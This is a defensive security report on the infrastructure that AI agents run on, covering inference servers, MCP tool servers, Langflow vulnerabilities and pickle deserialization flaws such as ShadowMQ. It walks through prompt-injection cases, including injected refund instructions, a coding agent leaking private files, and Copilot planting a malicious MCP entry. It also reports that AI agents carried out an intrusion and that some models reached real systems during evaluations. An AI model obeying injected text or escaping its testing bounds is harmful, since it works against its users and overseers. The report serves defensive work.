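# Securing the servers, tools and orchestration that AI agents run on

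## The parts of an AI service and who attacks them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, defines an agent as a system whose central decision-maker is a model that plans, calls tools, acts on an outside environment and adjusts to what it observes. Unlike a chatbot, which answers in one pass, an agent may repeat this loop dozens of times for one task, reading files, querying databases and running code the model has just written.

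Securing the servers behind agents is mostly ordinary computer security, such as closing unneeded ports, checking who is calling, and keeping passwords away from programs that don't need them. It is harder than usual for two reasons. First, GPUs, the accelerator chips that run models, are expensive and a large model takes a while to load, so operators share each copy of the model among many customers and are reluctant to restart it. Second, the model can follow instructions in any text it reads, including text an attacker wrote.

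### One request, hop by hop

Suppose a clerk at an online shop asks a support application to check whether the shop charged customer 4417 twice, and to refund her if it did.

The application hands the sentence to the *agent runtime*, the process that runs the agent's loop. The runtime builds a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the clerk's sentence, anything the agent stored in earlier sessions, and a list of available tools with a description of each. It holds a key to the next server in the chain and often the clerk's login session, which lets an intruder in the runtime act as the clerk. The *orchestration layer* is the software that starts these runtimes, queues their jobs and passes work from one agent to another. It requires permission to start and stop programs across the company's machines, which gives an intruder who takes it over nearly all the access they need.

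The next part is the *model gateway*, a service between applications and models. It checks the runtime's key, picks a model, and forwards the prompt to an outside provider or to the company's own servers. The gateway holds the provider keys so that dozens of applications don't have to, which makes it an attractive target. An intruder there can run up bills on the company's accounts, read every prompt from every application, and rewrite the models' replies. The runtime carries out the actions in those replies and normally can't tell a real reply from a forged one, so an intruder in the gateway can direct the agents that use it.

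This shop runs its own model, so the gateway sends the prompt to an *inference server*, the program that loads a model onto GPUs and answers requests for its output. vLLM and SGLang are two common ones. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren et al., 2025) gives two reasons for keeping such a server running: many users can share one model, and the server loads the weights (the numbers that training produced) only once. One running copy of the server with its model is a *replica*. The prompt passes through four parts of the replica.

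- The API front end takes the request off the network, checks the caller's key if the operator has set one, and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A remote attacker meets the bugs in this parsing code first.
- The scheduler decides which requests the GPUs work on next. It puts requests from different customers into one batch because GPUs work more efficiently that way. The prompts of several *tenants*, the customers who share the server, therefore sit in one process at the same moment.
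- The GPU workers hold the weights and do the arithmetic. They may run as separate processes or on separate machines, exchanging messages that developers have tended to accept unchecked because they come from inside. A deserialization flaw that several inference servers shared, in code that turns received bytes back into program objects, sat on this internal path.
- The *KV cache* is the server's stored work on text it has already read.

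At each layer the model computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q comes from the tokens being processed, K and V come from all the tokens so far, and d is the length of the key vectors. K and V for old tokens do not change, so the server caches them. During prefill, the first phase, it computes K and V for the whole prompt. During decode, the second, it computes them only for each token it generates. vLLM stores the results in small pages of, say, 16 tokens, and a block table records where each request's pages are. An operator should guard all of this data as carefully as the prompt itself, because it derives from the prompt even though it is not readable text.

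An intruder on the inference server gets free computing and the prompts of every tenant in the batch, and can forge replies, as at the gateway. If the model is private, the intruder also gets its weights and any token the server uses to download them. The server's software is large, and much of the code running next to the weights comes from elsewhere. Ringlein and colleagues, writing about the difficulty of moving models between brands of GPU, count more than 70,000 lines of code in FlashAttention, one of the libraries vLLM relies on for the attention step, and 51,000 in another, FlashInfer, which also depends on many proprietary binary files.

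The reply comes back through the gateway to the runtime. It is a structured request to call the function that looks up charges, with customer 4417 as the argument. To make that call, the runtime contacts a *tool server*, a service that offers functions an agent can call. Many tool servers use the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in November 2024.

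MCP has three roles. The *host* is the application the person uses, here the support application with its agent. The *client* is the component inside the host that connects to tool servers, and the *server* provides the tools. In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) explain that the client requests a list of tools from the server, the model reads their descriptions and picks one, and the client makes the call and returns the result. They consider tools the main attack surface because the model treats the descriptions as trustworthy when it plans, even though a server can change its definitions after the user has approved them. The protocol also doesn't require a log of tool calls, so a shop that wants a record of who refunded whom has to build its own.

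The shop's tool server holds a password for the billing database, with the right to issue refunds, so an intruder on that server also gains access to the database. The server receives a well-formed call from a known client and generally has no way to determine whether it began with the clerk or with a stranger's text. It returns a list of charges and the customer's notes, which the runtime adds to the prompt and sends to the model. The KV cache can save the model server from reprocessing the earlier part of the prompt. If the notes contain a line telling the assistant to refund the last hundred orders to a certain card, the model may do it, and the loop continues until the refund is done. This is *prompt injection*, text placed in something a model reads that causes it to follow an attacker's instructions.

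### Containers, pods and the machine underneath

Few of these programs run on a bare machine. A *container* is a program packed with the files it needs and started with a restricted view of the disk, the network and other programs. Containers on one machine normally share its operating-system kernel. This makes them lighter than virtual machines, but they isolate programs less well because a bug in the kernel or the GPU driver can let a program escape its container.

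Kubernetes is the usual software for running containers across many machines. Each machine is a *node*, and the whole set is a *cluster*. The smallest unit is the *pod*, one or more containers that always run together on the same node and share a network address. A replica that fits on one machine is typically one pod. Unless the operator turns this off, Kubernetes also puts a token in each pod for authenticating to the cluster's control software. The token's permissions vary a lot between clusters, and an intruder who gets into a pod will look for the token early.

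Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack on the company's own platform for sharing models and datasets, which went up these layers one at a time. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the processing pipeline to run code on a single worker. From there the intruder gained control of the node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no sign of tampering with public models. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack, and the log of its actions ran to more than 17,000 events.

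### Where attackers start

Attackers' skill and motive are hard to know in advance. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face could not say which model had driven the intrusion. Eleven days later, it titled its technical account *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Intrusions can also happen without a criminal. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that same summer. It therefore makes more sense to sort attackers by what they can access on the first day.

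An attacker with no account can only send traffic to services that respond over the internet. If an inference server doesn't require a key, the attacker can do everything a customer can, without paying. The attacker's next aim is *remote code execution*, the ability to run a program of their choice on someone else's machine over the network.

A paying user has a valid key and can send prompts of any content and, within limits, any length, and can time the replies precisely, on hardware that other tenants are using. Researchers call this black-box access, meaning that the attacker can query the system and see its output. Gray-box access adds some inside knowledge, such as the standing instructions or the list of tools, and white-box access means having the model's weights. Shahriar and colleagues found that most published attacks on agents succeed with only black-box access, so an operator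 gains little by keeping the standing instructions secret.

An attacker who writes a malicious tool can add text to the agent's conversation. Narayan and colleagues assume that this attacker can register or take over tool servers, plant instructions in descriptions and results, and coordinate several servers in one session, but cannot access the client's internals or alter the model. Those limits are reasonable for a remote tool server, but they look optimistic for one installed on a developer's laptop, where it may run as a local program with the developer's own permissions. An attacker who writes a malicious software package has even more access, because the package runs inside the inference server or the runtime as soon as someone installs it. Hugging Face's intruder belongs in this category, but used a dataset instead of a package.

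An attacker who writes text that an agent reads needs no account and no server. In one case that Narayan and colleagues trace, the attacker posts an issue in a public code repository. A developer's coding agent reads it, follows the instructions inside, opens private files and publishes their contents in a public pull request. The agent had permission for each step. In another case, an injected prompt let its writer supply a malicious tool. The prompt caused GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to write an entry for the tool into the MCP settings of a second assistant, Claude Code, which loaded the entry at its next start.

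The last position belongs to an insider or host operator, such as an administrator, an employee of the cloud provider, or the owner of a rented GPU. This person can read the machine's memory and sets the access rules that restrict everyone else, so most of the usual controls don't stop them. An outsider who escapes from a pod to the node gains much the same powers.

Academic work tends to focus on attackers who supply text. Shahriar and colleagues report that most attacks in their survey target the stages where the model reasons and selects an action. Real intrusions seem to need less ingenuity. Martin reported that in most of the summer's test escapes, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

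### What they want

The simplest motive is to steal computing, since GPU time and provider keys are worth money to anyone. Stolen computing also supports further attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has named illegal resellers of model access as one reason AI-driven attacks are cheap, and these resellers presumably sell things like stolen gateway keys.

Some attackers want prompts, because people paste contracts, medical notes and source code into them. Many intruders want credentials, because they see the AI service only as a route into the billing system or the cloud account behind it. Others want to cause an outage, and they may not need to break in, because a few very long requests can occupy a GPU that many customers share.

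The size of the stolen data affects how a defender might notice the theft. Copying a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each means sending out 140 gigabytes, which ought to stand out in the *egress*, the traffic leaving the cluster. A password is a few dozen bytes, too small for an alarm on traffic volume to catch, so defenders have to keep it off the machine or make it expire.

### What an automated attack costs

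Until recently, an attack through several layers of a network took a skilled person days or weeks, which protected many networks with mediocre defenses. The best measurement of how AI has changed this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on AISI's earlier test network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the network was small and weakly defended.

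AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) covers a much harder one. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separate account systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and no planted way in. The model started on an attack machine with network access but no account on the company's systems. Its goal was to obtain the password hash of the research domain's chief administrator.

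*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, and its fastest cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were $429 and 42.6 hours. Dividing median cost by median time gives roughly $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model was cheaper because it finished sooner. With only 12 runs, its true success rate could be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, a success would cost around $215 if failed runs cost as much as successful ones.

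The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated endpoint protection, but nobody was watching or responding, so the models worked undisturbed for those 15.4 hours. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that a Windows feature that shields stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and that the software patches dated from before September 2026. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models pass off their traffic as internal and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, which removed a stage of the attack that the designers had intended.

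Some of this matters less than it seems, because most real networks are larger and messier than Zero Energy and include old systems that nobody has hardened. The safeguards are a real obstacle for now. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber rules, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the safeguards restrict only people who use the hosted model. When AISI compared models in 2025, those with freely downloadable weights trailed the leaders on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. AISI has since measured narrower gaps, but it warns that these do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. If the 2025 lag held, anyone could download a model comparable to Astra between May and September 2027.

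The $168 is the price of breaking into an office network of Windows machines, and it doesn't carry over to a GPU cluster. But attackers no longer have to be choosy about targets, and they seem to have noticed. In September, Martin wrote that attacks had not risen to match the year's record flow of software patches. Martin (2026) then reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November 24 the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and none of the weaknesses involved were new. For most operators, then, cheap and routine measures come first.

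The table lists the defenses that apply to each starting position. *Moving-target defense* means repeatedly changing or replacing parts of a system so that what an attacker has learned or gained stops being valid. *Rotation*, its most common form in model serving, means destroying a running instance and starting a fresh one from a trusted image.

| Starting position | What the attacker can do on day one | Defensive tasks |
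|---|---|---|
| Internet stranger | Send traffic to any endpoint that answers | Find every endpoint and close the open ones; stop code execution on inference servers |
| Paying user | Send chosen prompts and time the replies on shared hardware | Keep tenants apart; stop code execution on inference servers; keep the service up under deliberately expensive requests |
| Author of a malicious tool or package | Put text into the agent's prompt, or code into its runtime or inference server | Decide which tool servers an agent may use and with what authority; vet packages and model files; limit what the runtime can reach |
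| Author of text the agent reads | Steer the agent within the permissions it already has | Narrow the authority of each tool; limit the runtime's egress and credentials |
| Insider or host operator | Read memory and disks, change access rules | Protect weights and prompts on a host the owner does not trust |
| Any of these, once inside | Keep a foothold and move to other systems | Use moving-target defense, by rotation or by reconfiguring servers; detect the intrusion, evict the attacker and recover |

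## Finding every endpoint and closing the open ones

An *endpoint* is an address and port where a program answers network requests. The first job is to find the endpoints that answer requests from strangers and close the ones that strangers don't need. To do this, the operator lists every server, scans from outside the network, binds the servers to private addresses, requires a key, moves administrative functions out of strangers' reach, and scans again.

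### Listing the servers

The list should include every inference server, model gateway, tool server and *workflow builder*. A workflow builder, such as Langflow or Flowise, is a web application in which people assemble agents from ready-made blocks and run them. Workflow builders are part of the orchestration layer, and leaving one off the list is risky because it runs code by design and stores the keys that its workflows use.

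Asking each team what it runs turns up only what people remember. The cloud bill shows who is renting GPUs, Kubernetes can list its services, each machine can list the ports its programs listen on, and firewall logs show which machines connect to model providers. For each server, the operator should record an owner, an address and port, a version, who needs to reach it, and which credentials it holds. Tracking down the credentials is tedious, but the operator will need that list to replace them all if the server turns out to have been open.

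Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that it found self-hosted AI software in 90% of cloud environments and self-hosted models in 63%. So an operator whose list of endpoints is empty has probably missed something. A GPU charge or provider bill that no entry explains is also a sign of a gap.

### Scanning from outside

The scan should start from a machine with no special access, such as a server rented from another provider. It should cover every public address, all ports, and every hostname, because a proxy may use the hostname to choose the server. It should also include something meant to be public, such as the company website. If the scan misses the website, it is broken, and an otherwise clean result can't be trusted. If any other address answers but isn't in the list, the inventory, the firewall or both have failed.

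Attackers can often skip this work because Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, continually connects to addresses and stores the replies, which anyone can search by product name. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, ran such searches on July 4, 2026. They found 32,723 endpoints for Ollama and 1,221 for llama.cpp, both programs for running models on one's own hardware. Of the llama.cpp endpoints, 854 (70%) exposed full details of their models. They relied on stored replies and harmless checks that a host was up, and did not attack any systems.

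A hit shows that when Shodan last scanned the address, something there replied the way Ollama does. It doesn't prove that the server is still there, that it is real rather than a decoy, or that it will run a stranger's prompt. Even the 854 may include some protected servers, because an inference server can list its models to anyone and require a key only for prompts. The totals could be too high, because a home machine whose address changes may appear twice, or too low, because a server on an unusual port may not appear at all. The counts are good evidence that tens of thousands of servers are visible, but not that anyone can take over that many.

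Operators can confirm whether an endpoint on their own servers is open by sending it a short, harmless prompt without a key. If the model replies, the endpoint is open.

### What happens to an open server

Cohen and Fogel (2026), researchers at Pillar Security, ran a *honeypot*, a decoy that imitated exposed AI infrastructure and recorded what attackers did to it. It logged 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 875 a day. A session is not a break-in, and one busy scanner can produce thousands of sessions, but at that rate an open server probably won't go unnoticed for long.

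Cohen and Fogel traced some of this activity to a business that resells stolen model access, a trade known as *LLMjacking*. According to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, one group scans for open endpoints, and infrastructure linked to silver.inc tests which ones work. Silver.inc then sells discounted access to more than 30 model providers on Discord and Telegram, and accepts cryptocurrency or PayPal. The attackers look for ordinary oversights, such as Ollama on its default port without a key, model APIs open on port 8000, and tool servers with no access control.

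A company whose model access is being sold this way may notice heavy use at night or requests for models that none of its applications use. Another sign is a short prompt that only asks the model to name itself. Wiz recorded such prompts on gateways that still had their default master key. The reply helps an attacker decide whether to steal the key, use up the quota or move on.

Wiz's study covers 90 days of attacks on honeypots imitating Ollama, Langflow, Flowise, the agent framework LangChain, the database ChromaDB, the model gateway LiteLLM and other services. On LiteLLM, attackers exploited a flaw in the part that connects to tool servers. When the check on a caller's token failed, LiteLLM granted unrestricted access, so a one-character token was enough.

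Attackers also abused a LiteLLM function that tests a tool server's settings before they are saved. LiteLLM ran whatever command the settings contained. The attackers supplied one that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then replied as a genuine tool server would, so the test appeared to succeed. The attack required no account when combined with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework. Other researchers have linked the combined attack to the Qilin ransomware group.

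Some attacks on agent frameworks required no software flaw. Attackers sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command that looked up an internet address they controlled. They could tell from the lookup that the command had run, even without seeing the agent's reply. Wiz calls this blind prompt injection. It did not capture the wording of the prompts, but inferred them from the commands that followed. In the successful sessions, the attackers installed a miner on the server. An open chat endpoint can therefore allow remote code execution if the agent behind it has a command-line tool.

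Wiz's study describes how attackers work but gives no attack totals, so it doesn't show how often attacks happen. Wiz also sells products that address these problems. But outside evidence supports part of its account. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw in LiteLLM's test function to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

### Private addresses, keys and separate administration

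A server program *binds* to a network address, which determines where it will accept connections from. A program bound to the loopback address accepts them only from its own machine. One bound to a private address accepts them from the internal network, and one bound to all addresses accepts them from anywhere the firewall allows. An inference server usually needs connections only from its gateway, so it belongs on a private address with a firewall rule that admits only the gateway. In Kubernetes, an internal service address isn't enough, because every pod in the cluster can reach it by default.

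Binding has failed if the machine's list of listening ports shows "all addresses", or if an unrelated pod can connect. It can also be too restrictive, in which case the gateway loses contact with its replicas and health checks fail. Operators then tend to open everything to restore service, and someone has to remember to put the restrictions back.

Even if a server has a private address, a website can sometimes reach it through the browser of someone on the office network. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of July 2 warned of this risk in Langflow, whose permissive settings for requests from other sites could let any website steal a login token.

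Internal servers therefore need authentication as well. Each application should have its own key or certificate, so that the operator can revoke one without stopping the rest. The operator should also remove the vendor's default keys. When tested, every function should reject calls with no key, a made-up key or a revoked key. Testing only without a key could have missed the flaw that made LiteLLM accept any token. Authorization needs separate rules, which set what an agent may do with a tool after the tool server has accepted its key.

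Administrative functions include adding models, creating keys, reading logs and changing tool settings. They are far more dangerous than answering prompts, and far fewer people need them. Some servers handle both prompts and administrative requests on the same port. Ollama, for example, accepts commands to download and delete models at the same address as prompts. A proxy in front of the server can pass only the requests that applications need, while administrators use a separate address on a restricted network, with their own accounts. LiteLLM's test function should have been restricted to administrators in this way. If an administrative function doesn't refuse a request made with an ordinary application key, the separation has failed.

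### Langflow's automatic login

An operator can install Langflow's security updates and still have an open server. Through version 1.12.8, automatic login was on by default. This setting logs in every visitor as a *superuser*, an account with full administrative rights, without a password. A note in the code warned that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments", according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

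In a July 2 bulletin, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed that anyone who could reach the server could get a superuser token valid for 365 days. It warned the same day that this token gave access to a function that runs code, so strangers could take control of a default installation. IBM fixed both problems in version 1.10.1. Earlier fixes had shortened the token's life but still let anonymous callers get superuser sessions, as Trent explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026).

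Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a stolen token when getting a new one requires logging in. Here, anyone who could reach the server could request a new token when the old one expired, so the shorter lifetime added almost no protection against them.

On October 28, IBM disclosed four more flaws, affecting every version from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. The table lists each flaw's public identifier and IBM's severity score out of 10.

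| Flaw | Severity | Account needed | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Get past authentication |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with low privileges | Make Langflow's built-in assistant produce code that runs system commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Obtain poorly protected credentials |

IBM called one of the four flaws "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Another allowed code execution through the request an MCP client sends to list tools. Version 1.13.0, released on October 22, fixes all four and turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day but still has the flaws, so operators who chose the newest 1.12 release that day stayed vulnerable. IBM offers no workaround. The Hacker News notes that IBM does not say whether servers with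 automatic login turned off are safe, so turning it off is a poor substitute for upgrading.

Some operators who turned the setting off were already exposed for another reason. Horizon3.ai's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* (2026) describes a superuser account with a fixed, publicly known password in Langflow versions up to 1.10.1. Langflow was supposed to delete the account when an operator disabled automatic login, but it kept the account if anyone had used automatic login before. A stranger could then still log in with the vendor's password, even though the operator had done what the warning in the code implied. On July 14, IBM released version 1.10.2 to fix hard-coded credentials in the earlier versions.

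IBM also found that strangers could create their own accounts, which were active immediately under one documented setting. In what IBM called another incomplete fix, some of Langflow's MCP connections treated callers without credentials as the superuser. IBM also reported that anonymous callers could exploit a faulty restriction on Langflow's Python interpreter because automatic login was on.

Servers that nobody configures run on their default settings, and an unsafe default can let anyone exploit flaws that would otherwise require an account. Langflow's vendor fixed particular routes to a session, so the version number alone can't assure operators that strangers have no other way in. After each upgrade, someone has to check that Langflow refuses callers without credentials on its web and MCP interfaces, that default passwords fail, and that old tokens no longer work.

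Attackers were already exploiting older Langflow flaws. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that 275 internet addresses tried between August 19 and 31 to exploit a flaw that exposes the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Upgrading fixes that flaw, but anyone who already has the key may be able to forge logins until the operator replaces it. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another flaw that can be exploited without an account. By October 30, CISA's catalog listed six Langflow flaws, but neither of the two critical ones in IBM's October bulletin.

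In *Langflow*, Cornelißen (2026) advises operators whose Langflow instance was open to the internet to treat every provider and database key on it as stolen. Upgrading to version 1.13.0 is no longer enough, because that version has a flaw, published on December 3, that lets someone with an account read or alter data they shouldn't (Intruder, *CVE-2026-127067*, 2026). Version 1.13.1 fixes the flaw.

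### Scanning again

The second outside scan repeats the first, with the same positive control and the same calls with missing, false and revoked keys. It should run after every upgrade or firewall change, and on a schedule because people start new servers without telling anyone. If servers become exposed at random times, a weekly scan finds them after three and a half days on average and a daily scan after 12 hours. At the rate Cohen and Fogel recorded, 12 hours would bring about 440 attack sessions, though a new server probably gets fewer until scanners discover it. An alert that fires when someone opens a firewall rule is faster, but it won't catch a program whose login check has stopped working.

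If the same server keeps reappearing, a template or deployment script is usually recreating the open setting. The operator has to correct the template or script, or the next restart will undo the fix.

### What keys and a proxy cost

Checking a key takes no GPU time. The delay it adds comes mainly from the extra network hop to the gateway or proxy, and it matters more when the model starts to answer quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the time to the first token for four small models running on modest hardware. It ranged from 786 to 2,998 milliseconds for new prompts, and from 20 to 318 milliseconds when the server had already cached the beginning of the prompt.

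If a proxy in the same data center added 5 milliseconds, the delay would equal at most 0.6% of the wait for a new prompt, but 25% of the wait for the fastest cached reply. An agent that calls the model 40 times in a row would lose 0.2 seconds, which few users would notice. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a round trip of 78 milliseconds over a real long-distance connection. A proxy that added that much to each call would delay the same agent by about 3 seconds. The proxy should therefore sit near the model. It should also forward text as the model produces it, so that users don't have to wait for the complete reply.

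The proxy also adds a point of failure. If it works 99.9% of the time, everything behind it is unreachable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A second proxy would cut that to a few seconds if the two failed independently, but a bad configuration sent to both will stop both. A full gateway such as LiteLLM also has its own flaws, as Wiz's honeypots showed. If an operator needs only a key check, a plain web proxy is safer.

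Staff time is probably the larger cost. An operator with 40 applications who replaces each one's single key every 90 days makes about 160 replacements a year. At 15 minutes each, that takes 40 hours without automation. Upgrades add to this. An operator who followed only the Langflow fixes in 1.10.1, 1.10.2, 1.13.0 and 1.13.1 had four to install between July and early December. Upgrading to 1.13.0 meant backing up the database, the secret key and uploaded files, and preparing accounts for password login. Langflow's documentation warns that people who get locked out and reinstall can permanently lose their workflows.

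## Stopping attackers from running code on inference servers

Private addresses and keys keep most strangers away from an inference server, but the server still has to read prompts and images from customers, messages from its own worker processes, and model files from public repositories. A bug in the code that reads any of these can give the sender remote code execution.

Inference servers have more of this code than most web services. GPU workers constantly pass requests and results to each other. In Python, the main language of vLLM and SGLang, the easiest way to do this is to send whole program objects. Some model formats can also carry code. Chat templates, which turn a conversation into a single prompt, are small programs, and image decoders are large libraries that parse whatever a customer uploads.

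### How a pickled message runs code

*Pickle* is Python's built-in method for turning an object into bytes and back. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that the bytes contain instructions for rebuilding the object as well as its data, and that Python carries out those instructions as it reads them. An instruction can call a function with given arguments. A legitimate program might use this to rebuild a date or a matrix, but an attacker can call the function that runs system commands. An example from Antiproof does this in three lines of Python. The command runs before the receiving program has an object to inspect, so inspecting the object can't prevent the attack.

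Unpickling is dangerous when the bytes come over a network from someone unknown, though it does no harm when a program reads back a file it wrote itself. Many inference servers connect their workers with *ZeroMQ*, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives and unpickles a message in one step. A plain ZeroMQ socket, the point where messages arrive, doesn't check who is connecting. If the server uses recv_pyobj on a socket bound to all addresses, anyone who can reach the port can run code on the server. Requiring a key for the server's public API doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never uses that API.

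### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found this combination in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Meta fixed it that October. The researchers then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

The flaw spread partly through copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Researchers first saw the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, but the copying they document starts with vLLM, so the evidence doesn't show that the flaw started at Meta. TensorRT-LLM's developers may have picked the same convenient function on their own. A fix in one project doesn't fix the copies in others, so when a flaw appears in vLLM, people who run SGLang should check their own servers without waiting for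 an SGLang advisory.

Oligo also searched the internet for the bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens, and found thousands of exposed ZeroMQ sockets. Any program that uses ZeroMQ sends those bytes, so the number of vulnerable sockets is unknown, although some clearly belonged to production inference servers.

The flaw was harder to exploit in some servers than in others. In vLLM's older engine, V0, the vulnerable code ran on the secondary machines of a multi-machine deployment. These machines connected out to the primary, so an attacker first had to control the primary or intercept traffic to it. A separate vLLM flaw was much easier to exploit. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025) describes the use of pickle over unsecured ZeroMQ sockets in vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between servers. Those sockets listened on every network interface. The flaw scored 9.8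 out of 10 for severity and was fixed in vLLM 0.8.5.

The pattern persisted in LMDeploy, another inference server, until version 0.16.0, released on August 19, 2026. According to *CVE-2026-76850*, an analysis of the flaw, if the operator had not set an API key, anyone could send LMDeploy an ordinary web request containing the address of a ZeroMQ socket. LMDeploy then connected to that address and unpickled whatever came back. A rule against unexpected outgoing connections would have stopped this, but a firewall that blocked incoming connections to internal ports would not have.

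### What the repairs guarantee

Developers repaired ShadowMQ in four different ways.

| Repair | Where | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, a text format for data | Llama Stack | Reading a message yields only data, such as text, numbers and lists | Anyone who can connect can still send false requests |
| msgpack, a compact binary format for data | Max Server | The same, if no fallback to pickle remains | False requests, as with JSON |
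| HMAC, a check based on a shared secret key | TensorRT-LLM | The server unpickles only messages from someone with the key | Anyone with the key can run code on the other workers |
| A new default engine | vLLM | Default installations don't run the vulnerable code | Anyone who switches back to V0 gets the flaw back |

According to BeyondMachines, Meta's version also uses Pydantic, a library that checks each message against a declared set of fields. BeyondMachines describes the vLLM flaw as not completely fixed, for the reason given in the table.

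With HMAC, the sender computes a short code from the message and a shared secret key. The receiver must recompute the code before unpickling the message, and discard the message if the codes differ. HMAC blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an intruder who takes over one worker gets the key and can use it to take over the rest. The best fix combines a data-only format, which prevents code execution, with authentication to prevent forged requests.

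None of this slows ordinary control messages much. If a processor hashes one gigabyte per second, the HMAC for a 10-kilobyte message takes 10 microseconds at each end. For a 100-megabyte block of KV cache it takes a tenth of a second, which users might notice, so large transfers may need faster hardware or a separate protected network. JSON usually makes binary data about a third larger because it has to represent the bytes as text, and msgpack avoids this. The bigger drawback is the extra programming, because pickle handles nearly any Python object automatically, while with JSON or msgpack someone has to decide how to represent each one.

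### SGLang and Sarathi-Serve since then

When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had incomplete fixes and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research framework, had none. Sarathi-Serve still seems to have no fix, so it should not serve real traffic.

SGLang's developers have fixed many individual flaws, but new ones of the same kind kept appearing through 2026. In March, Orca Security disclosed two more places where SGLang unpickled messages from unauthenticated callers. One was in the part that generates images and other media, and the other was in a feature that processes media inputs on separate machines. Version 0.5.10 fixed both.

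In May, a flaw emerged in the socket that passes work to the media generator's scheduler. CERT/CC recorded that this socket accepts connections on all addresses by default. Antiproof disputes this, saying that the code defaults to the local machine only, but that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide opens the socket to all addresses. Either way, operators who followed the guide left the socket open to all addresses.

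In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another open socket, for which no patch was available. By then the developers had begun moving to msgpack, but SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, which controls the use of pickle between processes, still defaulted to true.

Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, again without patches. One let an attacker get past SafeUnpickler, a filter that blocked a list of dangerous functions. A blocklist has to include every dangerous function in Python and in every installed library, and a single omission is enough for an attacker. A list of permitted types is safer because leaving one out only causes an error.

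SGLang has since reached version 1.0, and its published list of settings did not include the pickle switch as of December 3. The developers may have removed pickle from that path, or may have left the switch undocumented. An operator can find out by searching the installed code for `recv_pyobj`, `pickle.loads` and `dill.loads` (dill extends pickle) and checking which of those calls handle data from the network.

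Attackers can also run code on inference servers that don't use pickle. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) covers an October flaw in SGLang 0.5.10 through 0.5.22, in which a filtering function ran a remote attacker's text as Python code. The inference program llama.cpp is written in C and C++, where memory errors are the usual danger. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports one in the optional component that spreads a model over several machines. If a client asked it to copy data into a tensor with zero elements, the component skipped its size check and wrote to memory outside the tensor. The developers fixed this on November 24, two days before the flaw was made public.

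### Code inside model files

Many model files for PyTorch, the library that most inference servers use for their arithmetic, are pickles too, so loading one from a stranger can run the stranger's code. Zero Day Initiative's *CVE-2025-23298* shows this in Merlin, NVIDIA's software for recommendation systems. A malicious object placed among the saved weights ran as soon as Merlin unpickled them.

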